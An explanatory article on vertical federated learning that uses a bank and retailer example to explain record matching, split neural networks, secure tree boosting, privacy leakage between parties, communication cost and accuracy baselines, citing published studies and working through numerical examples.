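# Privacy, communication cost and predictive accuracy in vertical federated learning

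## How organisations train one model on different data about the same people

Vertical federated learning lets organisations that hold different information about the same people train one predictive model together without pooling their records. For example, a bank knows its customers' incomes and debts and which borrowers failed to repay, while a retailer in the same town knows what many of the same people buy. A model trained on both sets of data would presumably predict defaults better than one trained on bank records alone, but commercial secrecy and data protection law often keep either company from giving its database to the other. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Machine Learning*, defined the vertical setting using the example of a bank and an e-commerce firm. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022), in their survey *Vertical Federated Learning*, mention a local bank and a local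 retailer, and point out that companies from different industries are more inclined to collaborate than to compete.

The features of a person are the recorded facts a model uses to make its prediction, here income, debts and purchases. The label is the outcome to predict, here default or repayment. A model contains adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the labels. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases, and it determines which way to move the weights.

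### Same features or same people

The organisations' combined data can be viewed as one table, with a row for each person and a column for each feature. Yang and colleagues classified federated learning by how this table is divided among the organisations. In a horizontal split, each organisation holds complete rows, as when two regional banks record the same facts about different customers. In a vertical split, the organisations hold different columns for largely the same rows, as the bank and the retailer do. The European Union's *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025) adopts this division and also distinguishes federations of many personal devices from federations of a few organisations. Vertical learning typically takes place among organisations.

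The main algorithm for the horizontal case is easy to state. In federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, designed for mobile phones, a server sends the current weights *w* to the participants. Each participant trains the model on its own data for a while and sends the changed weights back, and the server averages them, giving more weight to participants with more records. The procedure makes sense because the loss over all records is itself a weighted average,

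$$f(w)=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,F_k(w),$$

where participant *k* holds $n_k$ of the $n$ records and can compute its own part $F_k$ without help from anyone.

Even here, averaging two networks makes sense only if each weight plays roughly the same role in both. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate samples of 600 images each. Averaging the networks produced a bad model when they had started from different random weights. When they had started from the same weights, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone.

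With a vertical split, that condition fails. The retailer's weights apply to groceries and clothing, the bank's to salaries and debts, and the two sets need not be equal in number. Averaging a weight on income with a weight on nappies would produce a meaningless number. The retailer also has no labels, so it cannot train a default model by itself. If the bank gave it the labels, the two companies could train separate models and average the predictions, but the bank would have disclosed its list of defaulters, and neither model could learn a pattern that appears only in the combined data, such as debts and luxury purchases rising together. In general, the loss for a single customer depends on both companies' columns, so computing the training objective itself requires communication, as *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026) notes.

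After training, each regional bank has the whole model and uses it alone. The bank and the retailer each have only part of the model, so they have to cooperate again for every new loan applicant. *HybridFL* (2026), a paper on detecting financial crime, makes this point about finance in particular.

Horizontal learning dominates at least some fields. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction*, reviewed 22 studies and found that most were horizontal; one exception split the detection of abnormal heart sounds between a party with labels and a party without. Accounts of commercial use of the vertical method differ. Liu and colleagues, several of whom work at the Chinese bank WeBank, report that the number of commercial projects has grown significantly, and mention WeBank's own risk models, built with an invoice agency. But Wu, Qin and colleagues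 (2025), in *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice*, say that very few systems have reached real-world use, despite interest from industry.

### Finding the people in common

Before training, the two companies have to find out which customers they share, but neither wants to show the other its full list. They can use private set intersection, a cryptographic protocol that finds the entries common to both lists and reveals nothing else about the lists except their sizes.

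*Privacy-preserving record linkage using local sensitive hash and private set intersection* (2022) describes a version based on Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Both companies turn each customer's identifier *x*, a phone number for instance, into a code *H(x)* with the same public function. The bank raises its codes to a secret power *a*, the retailer raises its own to a secret power *b*, and they swap the results. Each company then applies its own secret power to the list that it has received. For a shared customer the two routes end at the same value, since

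$$(H(x)^a)^b=(H(x)^b)^a,$$

and for anyone else they do not. The retailer returns the bank's list, now doubly encrypted, and the bank compares it with the retailer's. The bank thereby learns which of its customers also shop there. One further message gives the retailer the same knowledge.

In *PyVertical*, an open-source framework (Romanini, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2021), each party then discards the records without a match and sorts the rest by identifier. Row *n* then describes the same person in every party's data, and these rows are called the aligned samples. When several organisations contribute features, the label holder runs the protocol with each of them separately and announces only the overall intersection, and the contributors never learn each other's identities.

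However, the matching itself may show the retailer who banks with its partner, and being a bank's customer or a hospital's patient can be confidential. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Vertical Federated Learning without Revealing Intersection Membership*, therefore replace the intersection with a private set union. The parties train on everyone in either list, using synthetic features and labels to fill the gaps, so that neither side learns who is in both.

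Exact matching is also a somewhat idealised assumption. Wu and colleagues drew samples of 1,000 databases from WikiDBs, a public collection extracted from Wikidata, and examined pairs that might plausibly be used to train a model together. Only 0.2 per cent of the pairs matched fully, and another 3.5 per cent matched in part. In 70.9 per cent, the databases shared columns but no record matched exactly, and the remaining 25.4 per cent had no column in common. The tables in this collection average 118 rows and are unlike customer files, so the figures do not predict the overlap between a bank and a shop that both store phone numbers. They are still a good reason not to treat perfectly aligned samples, which most existing methods assume, as the norm.

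### One model in two places

The bank, which holds the labels, is the active party. The retailer, which contributes only features, is a passive party, and there may be several passive parties. The active party usually runs the server, which combines the parties' messages and computes the loss. Names for these roles vary widely in the literature. Wu and colleagues use "primary" and "secondary" parties. "Host" and "guest" are more confusing because papers use them inconsistently. In *Practical Vertical Federated Learning with Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2022), the host computes the loss, but in the heart-sound study that Li and colleagues list, the guest has the labels and the host has none.

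SplitNN, the neural-network form of the method, cuts one network into pieces. Each party has a local model $G$ with weights $\theta$, which turns the party's features $x$ for one customer into a list of numbers, the embedding $h=G(x;\theta)$. The server has a combining model $F$ with weights $\psi$, which turns the embeddings into a prediction. For a customer with label $y$ the loss is

$$\ell = L\big(F(\psi;\,h_{\text{bank}},\,h_{\text{retailer}}),\,y\big).$$

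One pass runs as follows. The parties take the same batch of aligned samples, perhaps a hundred customers. Each runs its local model on its own columns and sends the embeddings to the server. The server lays the two embeddings of each customer end to end, feeds them through the combining model, obtains a probability of default and compares it with the label. From here the calculation runs backwards. The server works out how the loss changes with the weights of the combining model and adjusts them. It also works out how the loss changes with every number in the retailer's embeddings, and sends these rates to the retailer. This message is the returned gradient. The retailer knows neither the labels nor the combining model, but it does know how its embeddings depend on its own weights, and the chain rule of calculus supplies the missing link:

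$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta}=\sum_i \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_i}\,\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial \theta},$$

with the sum running over the customers in the batch. The retailer adjusts its weights, the bank does the same with its local model, and the next batch begins. Embeddings sent to the server and gradients sent back make up one exchange. Standard training needs one exchange for every batch, and for that reason the name step-by-step training suits it.

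*A Communication-Efficient Collaborative Learning Framework for Distributed Features* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2019) considers a logistic regression in which each party sends a single number per customer and the combining model adds them up. Suppose that the bank's columns give 0.4 for some customer and the retailer's give 0.6. The logistic function turns the sum, 1.0, into a default probability of 0.73. The customer defaulted, so the label is 1 and the returned gradient is 0.73 − 1 = −0.27. If the retailer has recorded a value of 2 for some feature of this customer, and the step size is 0.1, the weight on that feature rises by 0.1 × 0.27 × 2 = 0.054. Similar shoppers will then get a slightly higher risk score next time. In this simple form, the returned gradient reveals the labels, because it is negative for defaulters and positive for everybody else.

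Ceballos, Sharma and colleagues (2020) point out in *SplitNN-driven Vertical Partitioning* that running a network's layers in two places is functionally identical to running them in one, and that the chain rule guarantees the same for the gradients. SplitNN therefore computes what a single network of the same shape would compute on pooled data. The shape matters a little, because the bank's and the retailer's features are combined only at the server, while an ordinary network can mix them from the first layer on.

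Instead of joining the embeddings end to end, the server can add, average or multiply them, or keep the largest value in each position. Ceballos and colleagues compared all five methods. In one test, they divided the 300 numerical features of about 4,800 sentences from financial news among four parties. Accuracy ranged from 0.72 when the server multiplied the embeddings to 0.77 when it added or averaged them. Adding and averaging require embeddings of equal length, but they also allow protocols in which the server learns only the total. In the same test, when the server kept the largest values, accuracy fell from 0.76 with all four parties to 0.63 when three of them dropped out at prediction time.

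Ceballos and colleagues had split those features arbitrarily. Romanini and colleagues tested PyVertical by giving one party the left halves of handwritten digits and another the right halves, and called the result a proof of concept. Wu and colleagues say that most studies divide the columns evenly, yet in 66 per cent of their database pairs one side had fewer than half as many columns as the other. Experiments with artificial splits can show that a protocol works, but they are weaker evidence of what a bank would gain from a particular retailer.

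The parties can train decision trees instead of neural networks, as *Networked Information Aggregation for Binary Classification* (2026) describes, but they then have to coordinate repeatedly on where each tree should branch.

### Curious partners and the defences against them

Each organisation keeps its raw records, but the messages it sends are derived from them, and the European Union's report warns against assuming that exchanged data are anonymous. How much protection the parties need depends on what they expect of each other. The usual assumption is that they are honest but curious. *Privacy Against Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) defines such a party as one that obeys the protocol exactly but may try to infer the other side's features from whatever it receives. Yang and colleagues also assume that the parties do not collude, and they consider a two-party protocol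 secure if a curious party learns nothing about the other's data beyond what its own input and the output reveal.

This assumption is a fair starting point for two companies under contract, but it excludes a party that cheats. Yang and colleagues describe how a party can fake its input by setting everything to zero except one feature of one record, and so discover the other side's contribution to the score for that record.

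Three main tools protect data from curious parties. One of them, homomorphic encryption, allows some arithmetic on encrypted data without decrypting it. *Privacy Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (Titu, Liang and Wang, 2021) describes the Paillier scheme as frequently used in federated learning. In this scheme, multiplying two encrypted numbers produces the encryption of the sum of the original numbers, so a server can add up contributions that it cannot read.

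Secure multiparty computation protocols let several machines compute a result together without seeing one another's inputs. Jin, Rachuri and colleagues (2026), in *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning*, use these protocols to divide the central server's work among several servers. They also apply differential privacy to the model before release, because a finished model can reveal something about its training data.

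Differential privacy uses enough random noise that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a small extra allowance in many versions. The privacy budget is ε, and a smaller budget means stronger protection.

The bank and the retailer therefore have three quantities to watch: the communication cost, meaning the number of exchanges and the size of the messages; the loss of predictive accuracy compared with a model trained on all the data in one place; and the amount that each can learn about the other's records. Liu and colleagues observed in 2019 that encryption adds heavy communication and that differential privacy reduces precision. *Networked Information Aggregation for Binary Classification* cites recent surveys that still treat message size and the number of rounds as a dominant practical limit. Improving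 one quantity does not always worsen another. A retailer that sends its embeddings less often saves time and may also reveal less to the bank. The question is how far the two companies can improve one quantity before another gets worse.

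## Communication cost: why every training step needs an exchange

Step-by-step training needs an exchange for every batch because neither company can work out its own gradient alone. Logistic regression, the simplest case, already has this property. The score of customer *i* is the sum of two contributions,

$$s_i = x_i^{B}\theta_B + x_i^{R}\theta_R,$$

where $x_i^{B}$ and $x_i^{R}$ are the bank's and the retailer's features, and $\theta_B$ and $\theta_R$ are the weights on them. In their 2019 paper, Liu and colleagues derive the gradient for any loss that depends on such a sum, a class that also includes linear regression and support vector machines. For logistic regression and a batch of *n* customers, with σ for the logistic function and $y_i$ for the label, the retailer's gradient is

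$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_R}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(\sigma(s_i)-y_i\big)\,x_i^{R}.$$

The retailer has $x_i^{R}$ but cannot compute the factor that multiplies it, because the factor depends on the bank's features, through $s_i$, and on the label $y_i$. The bank has both, but it needs the retailer's contribution to $s_i$ to compute the factor. For each customer, the retailer must therefore send the bank one number, its contribution to the score, and the bank must send one back, the factor.

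Take two customers who look identical to the retailer. Both have the value 2 for its only feature, so with a weight of 0.3 the retailer contributes 0.6 to each score. The bank also uses one feature, with a weight of 0.2. The first customer has a value of 2 there and defaulted; the second has a value of −3 and repaid. The bank's contributions are 0.4 and −0.6, which makes the scores 1.0 and 0, the default probabilities 0.731 and 0.5, and the missing factors −0.269 and 0.5. The retailer's gradient is

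$$\tfrac12\big(-0.269\times 2+0.5\times 2\big)=0.231,$$

and with a step size of 0.1 its weight falls from 0.3 to 0.277. If the second customer had defaulted as well, the second factor would have been −0.5 and the gradient −0.769, and the weight would have gone up. Nothing in the retailer's own column distinguishes the two cases.

The factors also go out of date as soon as the weights change. In the same step, the bank's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.302, the scores move to 1.158 and −0.352, and the factors become −0.239 and 0.413. The retailer's next gradient should be 0.174. If the retailer skipped the exchange and reused the old factors, it would compute 0.231 again and take a step about a third too long. Training often still works with errors of this size for a few steps, and methods that reduce the number of exchanges rely on that, but the standard algorithm uses fresh factors at every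 step.

The number of exchanges therefore equals the number of training steps, which is large. Liu and colleagues note that the standard method converges at the same rate as ordinary stochastic gradient descent, with an error bound of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ after *T* steps, where error is the average squared length of the gradient. Halving this bound takes four times as many exchanges.

In SplitNN the missing factor is a list of numbers, as long as the embedding. Suppose that the server's combining model has one hidden layer and computes the score $s = v\cdot\varphi(W_B h_B + W_R h_R)$ from the two embeddings $h_B$ and $h_R$, where *v*, $W_B$ and $W_R$ are the server's weights and φ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. By the chain rule, the returned gradient for one customer is

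$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_R}=\big(\sigma(s)-y\big)\,W_R^{\top}\big[v\circ\varphi'(W_B h_B+W_R h_R)\big],$$

with ∘ for entry-by-entry multiplication. The right-hand side contains the label, the server's weights and the bank's embedding. The retailer has none of these, and all of them except the label change after every update.

### Decision trees

Companies often prefer decision trees to neural networks for tables of customer data. A decision tree sorts customers by a series of questions, such as whether their debts exceed 5,000, and gives each final group, or leaf, a score. Gradient boosting builds many trees in sequence, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. *SecureBoost* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2019) adapted this method to vertically split data. The adapted method also needs repeated exchanges.

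The reason lies in how the algorithm chooses a question. For every customer the active party computes $g_i$ and $c_i$, the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the current prediction. A question that divides a group of customers into a left and a right part has the gain

$$\frac12\left[\frac{G_L^2}{C_L+\lambda}+\frac{G_R^2}{C_R+\lambda}-\frac{G^2}{C+\lambda}\right]-\gamma,$$

where *G* and *C* are the sums of $g_i$ and $c_i$ over the whole group, the subscripts mark the sums over its two parts, and λ and γ are constants that discourage complicated trees. To find out whether grocery spending above some threshold makes a good question, somebody has to add up $g_i$ over the customers who spend more than that. The retailer knows who those customers are, and the bank knows the $g_i$.

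At the start of each tree, the bank encrypts $g_i$ and $c_i$ for all customers, because the unencrypted values would reveal the labels, and sends them to the retailer. The retailer groups the customers into bins by the value of each feature, adds up the encrypted numbers in each bin and returns the sums. The bank decrypts the sums, compares the gains of all possible questions, including its own, and notifies the party that owns the best one. That party records the threshold and reports which customers go left. The parties repeat the search for the new groups, layer by layer. A finished tree changes the predictions, and therefore every $g_i$ and $c_i$, so the bank must encrypt and send them again for the next tree.

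Chen, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *SecureBoost+*, estimate that one tree requires the parties to send

$$2n_i+2\,n_b\,n_f\,n_n$$

encrypted numbers, for $n_i$ customers, $n_f$ features, $n_b$ bins per feature and $n_n$ nodes in the tree. With a million customers, 2,000 features, 32 bins and 32 nodes (a depth of five), the total is about 6.1 million. By packing several numbers into one ciphertext, Chen and colleagues reduce it to about 1.3 million. The exchanges are large but fairly few. Their experiments used 25 trees of depth five, which makes 125 searches if the parties handle each layer in one go, whereas a neural network may need thousands of exchanges for a single pass over the data. Chen and colleagues also let the parties take turns, so that the bank builds some trees, or the lower layers of every tree, from its own features without sending anything. They recommend this for data that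 are evenly divided between the parties.

Training trees takes far fewer exchanges if the retailer reveals more at the start. *Tree-based Models for Vertical Federated Learning* (Qian, Xie and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods like SecureBoost, which send information about labels to the passive parties, from methods in which the passive parties send information about features to the active party. In the feature-sending methods, the retailer ranks its customers on each feature and sends the rankings once, before training. The bank can then choose every question in the tree without consulting the retailer. It sees each question only as, for instance, a split at the 120th-ranked value of the retailer's fifth feature, and only the retailer can look up what that feature and value are. However, the bank learns which customers spend more than others unless the retailer adds noise to the rankings,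 which may reduce accuracy.

### Exchanges, bytes and elapsed time

Papers report communication cost as a number of exchanges, as a quantity of data or as elapsed time, and an improvement in one of these may leave another unchanged. For a fixed connection they are related by

$$T_{\text{comm}} = R\times\left(\text{latency}+\frac{\text{bytes per exchange}}{\text{bandwidth}}\right),$$

where *R* is the number of exchanges. Latency is the time that even the shortest message and its reply spend travelling, and bandwidth is the amount of data that the line carries per second.

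Suppose that the bank and the retailer share 1,000,000 aligned customers, use batches of 128 and send embeddings of 128 numbers at four bytes each. One pass over the data takes 7,813 exchanges. Each exchange sends 128 × 128 × 4 bytes, or 65.5 kB, to the server and the same amount back, because the returned gradient has one entry for every entry of the embedding. The pass therefore moves about 1.02 GB. With a latency of 50 milliseconds per exchange, the parties spend 391 seconds waiting for messages to arrive, and at 100 megabits per second the transfer takes another 82 seconds. The table shows how changing one setting at a time affects these figures.

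| One pass over 1,000,000 customers | Exchanges | Data | Latency | Transfer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 7,813 | 1.02 GB | 391 s | 82 s | 473 s |
| Embeddings of 32 numbers | 7,813 | 0.26 GB | 391 s | 20 s | 411 s |
| Line of 1 gigabit per second | 7,813 | 1.02 GB | 391 s | 8 s | 399 s |
| Latency of 10 ms | 7,813 | 1.02 GB | 78 s | 82 s | 160 s |
| Batches of 1,024 | 977 | 1.02 GB | 49 s | 82 s | 131 s |

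Cutting the data by three quarters saves only 13 per cent of the time here, while larger batches save 72 per cent without reducing the amount of data sent. On a slower line, cutting the data would save more time than enlarging the batches. Transfer takes longer than latency once the bandwidth drops below about 21 megabits per second, and encryption raises that threshold because it makes every message longer. This may explain why authors disagree about where the bottleneck lies. *Towards Communication-efficient Vertical Federated Learning Training via Cache-enabled Local Updates* (Fu, Miao and colleagues, 2022) attributes it to the low bandwidth of long-distance connections. In their survey, Liu and colleagues mention distance and uneven networks as well as the size of encrypted data.

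Larger batches may require more passes through the data, however, which reduces the saving. In *PubSub-VFL*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on a million synthetic records with different batch sizes. Running time fell from 988 seconds with batches of 16 to 93 seconds with batches of 256, then rose to 866 seconds with batches of 1,024. The amount of data sent followed a similar pattern, falling from 1,298 MB to 439 MB and then rising to 1,070 MB. They attribute the rise to slower convergence.

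Other published figures also show that passes over the data, bytes sent and training time are only loosely related. In *PBM-VFL* (2025), two methods both took ten passes over a data set shared by five parties to reach 80 per cent accuracy on the training data, but one sent 0.22 GB and the other 0.38 GB. *NOMAI* (2026), which describes federated training under secure multiparty computation, gives a case in which the number of bytes hardly affects training time. Its formula for the time of one training step is computing time plus the number of rounds times the latency. One small network needs 14 rounds per step, so a step takes 143 milliseconds at a latency of 10 milliseconds and 1.40 seconds at a latency of 100 milliseconds. Computing takes about 3 milliseconds of each step, and the parties spend the rest waiting for messages.

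Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a model on encrypted credit-card data across two machines. Standard training took only 46 exchanges to reach their highest target, but communication lasted 30.7 minutes, or 40 seconds per exchange, compared with about 60 milliseconds in the example of the bank and the retailer. Computing took a further 32.2 minutes, so even instant communication would have cut the total time by slightly less than half.

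### What counts as a round

The number of exchanges depends on what is counted. Liu and colleagues count one round per training step, however many parties take part. With $K$ parties, a round comprises $2(K-1)$ messages, since every party other than the label holder sends one and receives one. Models that cannot reduce the parties' contributions to a sum may need a message from every party to every other, which makes $K^2-K$ messages per round. One of Liu and colleagues' tests has seventeen parties, so each round takes 32 messages and would take 272 if every party had to message every other.

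Irureta, Imaz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Active Participant-Centric Vertical Federated Learning*, count each direction and each partner separately. For *E* passes over *M* records in batches of *N*, their total is

$$2\cdot E\cdot\left\lceil\frac{M}{N}\right\rceil\cdot(K-1).$$

By this rule, the bank and the retailer's pass of 7,813 exchanges counts as 15,626 rounds. If the bank had three partners instead of one, the count would be 46,878, while Liu and colleagues would still count 7,813. The lower count is the better guide to latency because messages to different partners can travel at the same time, but the higher count better reflects the amount of data sent, which grows with every partner.

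The choice affects headline figures. Irureta and colleagues say that their method, in which each passive party sends its embeddings once, reduces the number of rounds by up to 4,200 times. The figure comes from a test with 10,000 aligned hospital records, where SplitNN took an average of 4,290 rounds, or 2,145 exchanges, and their method took one round. The reduction in bytes is much smaller, because the single transmission contains the embeddings of all the patients, while each SplitNN message contains one batch. SplitNN sends every embedding once per pass and returns a gradient of the same length, so over *E* passes it moves 2*E* times as much data if both methods use embeddings of equal length. If the batches held 128 records, 4,290 rounds correspond to about 29 passes, and the method sends roughly 57 times less data. That is still a large reduction, but the 4,200 figure should not be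 read as a reduction in traffic or time.

A single count of exchanges is also adequate only if every message to the server gets one reply of similar size. *DPZV* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that this holds for ordinary gradient methods, where the backward message is about as large as the forward one. In the DPZV method, a passive party uploads its embeddings once and the server then sends several very short replies, each of which allows another update. This could count as one exchange or several, depending on the definition, so only the number of bytes sent in each direction describes it properly.

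### Waiting for the slower party

The formula for communication time leaves out computing, and in vertical training the parties' computing times interact. Qian and colleagues point out that each party computes a little, waits for somebody else's result and computes again. Liu, Liu and colleagues model the time for one step as

$$T_{\text{step}}=\max(T_{\text{active}},\,T_{\text{passive}})+\frac{E_b+G_b}{\text{bandwidth}},$$

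where $E_b$ and $G_b$ are the sizes of the embeddings and of the returned gradient. The slower party sets the pace. If the bank's computers need 40 milliseconds per batch and the retailer's need 10, computing adds 313 seconds to the 473 seconds of communication in the first row of the table. The retailer's processors are then busy for 78 of 785 seconds, or about a tenth of the time. Even this is somewhat optimistic, since the server cannot start on the combining model until the last embeddings have arrived.

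PubSub-VFL lets the parties work on several batches at once. In a publish/subscribe design, the sender posts a message to a named channel and carries on, and the recipient collects it when ready. Each batch has its own number and two channels, one for embeddings and one for gradients, so messages about the same customers stay together even when they arrive out of order. A worker process at the retailer can post the embeddings of batch 12 and move on to batch 13. In the experiments, each channel stores up to five embeddings or five gradients and discards the oldest when it is full. If a message does not arrive within ten seconds, the waiting worker drops the batch, and the system gives it to another pair of workers. Before training starts, the system measures how fast each party computes and chooses the batch size and number of workers to keep the parties in balance.

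On the synthetic records, PubSub-VFL reached a target accuracy of 91 per cent in about a seventh of the time the best competing system needed. Across all comparisons, Liu, Liu and colleagues report a speed-up of two to seven times, with processor use of up to 91 per cent. The advantage was clearest when the parties had unequal computing power. When one party had 50 processor cores and the other 14, PubSub-VFL used 87 per cent of the processor capacity, against 42 per cent for the best competitor. Adding workers helped only up to a point. Training took 668 seconds with eight workers per party, but 1,662 seconds with fifty, with much longer waits.

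Faster training did not reduce accuracy in these tests, but their setting was favourable. Both parties ran on one 64-core server, so no message crossed a long-distance line, and the model of step time omits latency, which was the largest item in the example of the bank and the retailer. In principle the design should hide latency too, because a party can work on other batches while a message travels, but the experiments mainly show better use of processors. The system also supports only two parties. Liu, Liu and colleagues tested the effect of removing each component on accuracy, but not on running time, so it is hard to tell how much of the speed comes from the channels and how much from the choice of batch size and workers.

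Asynchronous training lets each party update its model without waiting for the others. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the server keeps the latest embeddings from every party and uses them until new ones arrive. Wu and colleagues warn that parties may then update with outdated information and drift apart, and that the faster ones may dominate the training. Asynchronous training therefore reduces idle time at the risk of using outdated information, and it does not by itself reduce the number of messages.

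### An exchange for every prediction

After training, SplitNN still requires an exchange for every new loan applicant, but the exchange transfers little data. The bank sends an identifier, the retailer returns one 512-byte embedding, and no gradient goes back. On the line described above, the embedding takes 0.04 milliseconds to transfer and the bank waits 50 milliseconds for it, so almost all of the wait is latency.

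Trees can be slower because the parties may have to take turns. In SecureBoost, the bank knows the shape of each tree and which party owns each question, but not the other parties' thresholds. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a customer with a bill payment of 4,367. The active party owns the first question, finds that the payment is below the threshold of 5,000 and moves to the left branch. Another company owns the next question, so the active party has to ask it which way to go, and this continues until the customer reaches a leaf. If the retailer owned all five questions on a path, the bank would need five exchanges in succession, or a quarter of a second at 50 milliseconds each, although it can query many trees at the same time. Qian and colleagues describe an alternative in which every party goes through the whole tree by itself and marks the branches that its own features rule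 out. The parties then combine their marks to find the leaf, without having to take turns at every question.

A quarter of a second doesn't matter to a loan applicant, but it may be too long for online advertising, where a site has to choose an ad before the page loads. With several partners, the slowest one again determines the wait. *Complementary Knowledge Distillation for Robust and Privacy-Preserving Model Serving* (Gao, Wan and colleagues) therefore sets a time limit. The active party sends the identifier to all partners at once and computes its own prediction in the meantime. When the time limit expires, the active party combines whatever answers it has.

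Gao and colleagues tested the accuracy of this approach on ten million records of advertising clicks, with the features spread over five parties. They measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen ignored one. Random guessing scores 50 per cent. The active party alone achieved 72.5 per cent. AUC rose to 74.5 per cent with one partner's answer, 75.6 with two, 76.2 with three and 76.6 with all four. The last partner to answer adds less than half a point, so an advertiser might reasonably decide not to wait for it. But the researchers simulated the missing answers and did not measure real delays, so their results show how much a time limit reduces accuracy but not how much time it saves.

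Over the life of a model, these requests can outnumber the training exchanges. Ten passes over the bank's and the retailer's data take 78,130 exchanges, and a bank with 2,000 applications a day would make as many requests in about six weeks. Irureta and colleagues avoid these requests by training the active party's own model to imitate the joint embeddings, so that it can score a new applicant without contacting the other parties.

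## Predictive accuracy: what a loss is measured against

If the bank and the retailer exchange fewer messages, or add noise to them, their model may become less accurate. The size of the loss depends on which model theirs is compared with, and papers use three different ones.

### Three baselines

The pooled baseline is a model trained on all the parties' data in one place, and the local-only baseline is one that the bank trains on its own features, without the retailer. The third is ordinary step-by-step training. Let *A* be the share of new customers that a model classifies correctly, with a subscript for each baseline and $A_m$ for the method under test. The loss against the pooled baseline then has two parts:

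$$A_{\text{pool}}-A_m=(A_{\text{pool}}-A_{\text{step}})+(A_{\text{step}}-A_m).$$

The first part is what the companies lose by using the standard vertical method at all. With SplitNN it should be small, unless a pooled network of a different shape would do better. The second part is the price of the saved messages or the added protection. Neither part tells the bank whether it needed the retailer in the first place. For that, the bank has to look at the gain over its own model, preferably as a share of the gain that was available:

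$$r=\frac{A_m-A_{\text{local}}}{A_{\text{pool}}-A_{\text{local}}}.$$

The following scores are invented. The two columns differ only in how well the bank can predict defaults alone.

| | Bank with good features | Bank with poor features |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled baseline | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Step-by-step training | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| New method | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Local-only baseline | 80.9% | 65.0% |
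| Share of the available gain, *r* | 9% | 94% |

The new method scores one point below the pooled baseline and 0.6 points below step-by-step training, so a paper could fairly call it nearly lossless in both cases. But in the first case, the bank gains only a tenth of a point from the collaboration.

Something similar happens in real results. Cha, Sung and Park (2021), in *Implementing Vertical Federated Learning Using Autoencoders*, tested a single-exchange method on three datasets whose columns they had divided among imaginary sites. Compared with pooled training, accuracy fell by about 1.2 per cent for predictions of both income (from 0.83 to 0.82) and deaths in intensive care (from 0.81 to 0.80). On the income data, the joint model was one point better than the best single site, which reached 0.81. On the intensive-care data, it was seven points better than the best of the three sites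 with separate scores, which reached 0.73. On the third dataset, which covers 50 patients who had surgery for a tumour of the hearing nerve, accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.82, the same as one site achieved alone. Each patient makes up two per cent of that dataset, so the figures are very uncertain, and Cha and colleagues acknowledge that their results need cross-validation.

Theoretical work often uses a stricter form of the pooled baseline. *Networked Information Aggregation for Binary Classification* measures the excess loss $L(p)-L(p^*)$, where *L* is the average logarithmic loss and $p^*$ is the best logistic model on all the columns together. An example from the paper, reduced here to two companies, shows why a partner's features are hard to value in isolation. A hidden quantity *Z* determines the odds of default. The retailer's only column is *N*, which is noise unrelated to default,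 and the bank's only column is *Z* − *N*. If the retailer tested its column against the labels, it would find no relation. But adding the two columns gives *Z* exactly, so the pooled model is better than any model the bank can build alone.

The full example has *k* columns, and only the last is related to the label by itself. The parties take turns fitting a model to their own column and the score they received from the previous party, and no gradients are sent back. Each pass through all the parties adds only one more useful column. After *p* passes, with *p* smaller than *k*, the excess loss is therefore at least of order 1/*p*.

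### Accuracy, AUC and F1

Accuracy is a poor measure when one outcome is rare. If 50 of 1,000 loan applicants will default, a model that flags nobody is right about the other 950, so its accuracy is 95 per cent. A second model flags 60 applicants, 30 of whom do default. It makes 30 false alarms and misses 20 defaulters, so its accuracy is also 95 per cent, but only the second model is useful to the bank.

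The F1 score separates them. It combines precision, the share of flagged applicants who default, with recall, the share of defaulters whom the model flags:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where *TP* is the number of defaulters caught, *FP* the number of false alarms and *FN* the number of defaulters missed. The first model scores 0 and the second 60/110, or 0.55. AUC, the ranking measure from the advertising test, does not depend on where the bank sets the threshold for flagging.

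In the full income dataset that Cha and colleagues used, 37,155 of 48,842 people earn 50,000 or less, so a model that puts everybody in the lower group is right 76.1 per cent of the time. Cha and colleagues removed low earners at random until the two groups were equal, which lowered that figure to 50 per cent. Their score of 0.82 is therefore much better than 0.82 on the full data would be.

### What "lossless" means for decision trees

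Cheng and colleagues described SecureBoost as lossless. As Cha and colleagues summarise the proof, SecureBoost matches ordinary gradient boosting if both start from the same initial state with the same parameters. This is because encryption does not change the sums that determine each question in a tree. After decryption the bank has the same sums, apart from rounding, that it would have computed from pooled data, so it calculates the same gains and chooses the same best question. The first tree is then identical to the one built from pooled data, which makes the derivatives for the second tree identical, and the same reasoning applies to every later tree.

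This guarantee covers only the comparison between SecureBoost and a pooled model of the same kind, with the same bins, depth and number of trees. A different kind of pooled model may be better than both. The guarantee also fails if the parties change the search, for example by taking turns to build trees, as Chen and colleagues allow. And it doesn't cover the comparison with the local-only baseline. If the retailer's columns contain nothing useful, a lossless method will send millions of encrypted numbers per tree to reproduce a pooled model that is no better than the bank's own.

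### Comparing methods fairly

Claims about communication efficiency should be tested by comparing methods after they have sent the same amount of data. *Practical Vertical Federated Learning with Unsupervised Representation Learning*, which introduced a single-exchange method called FedOnce, therefore includes such a comparison. The researchers stopped SplitNN and SecureBoost as soon as each had sent as much data as FedOnce. At that point FedOnce was clearly more accurate than both, and on two datasets SecureBoost had not finished its first iteration. SplitNN caught up when it was allowed to continue, but on one set of handwritten characters it had to send 17 times as much data to do so.

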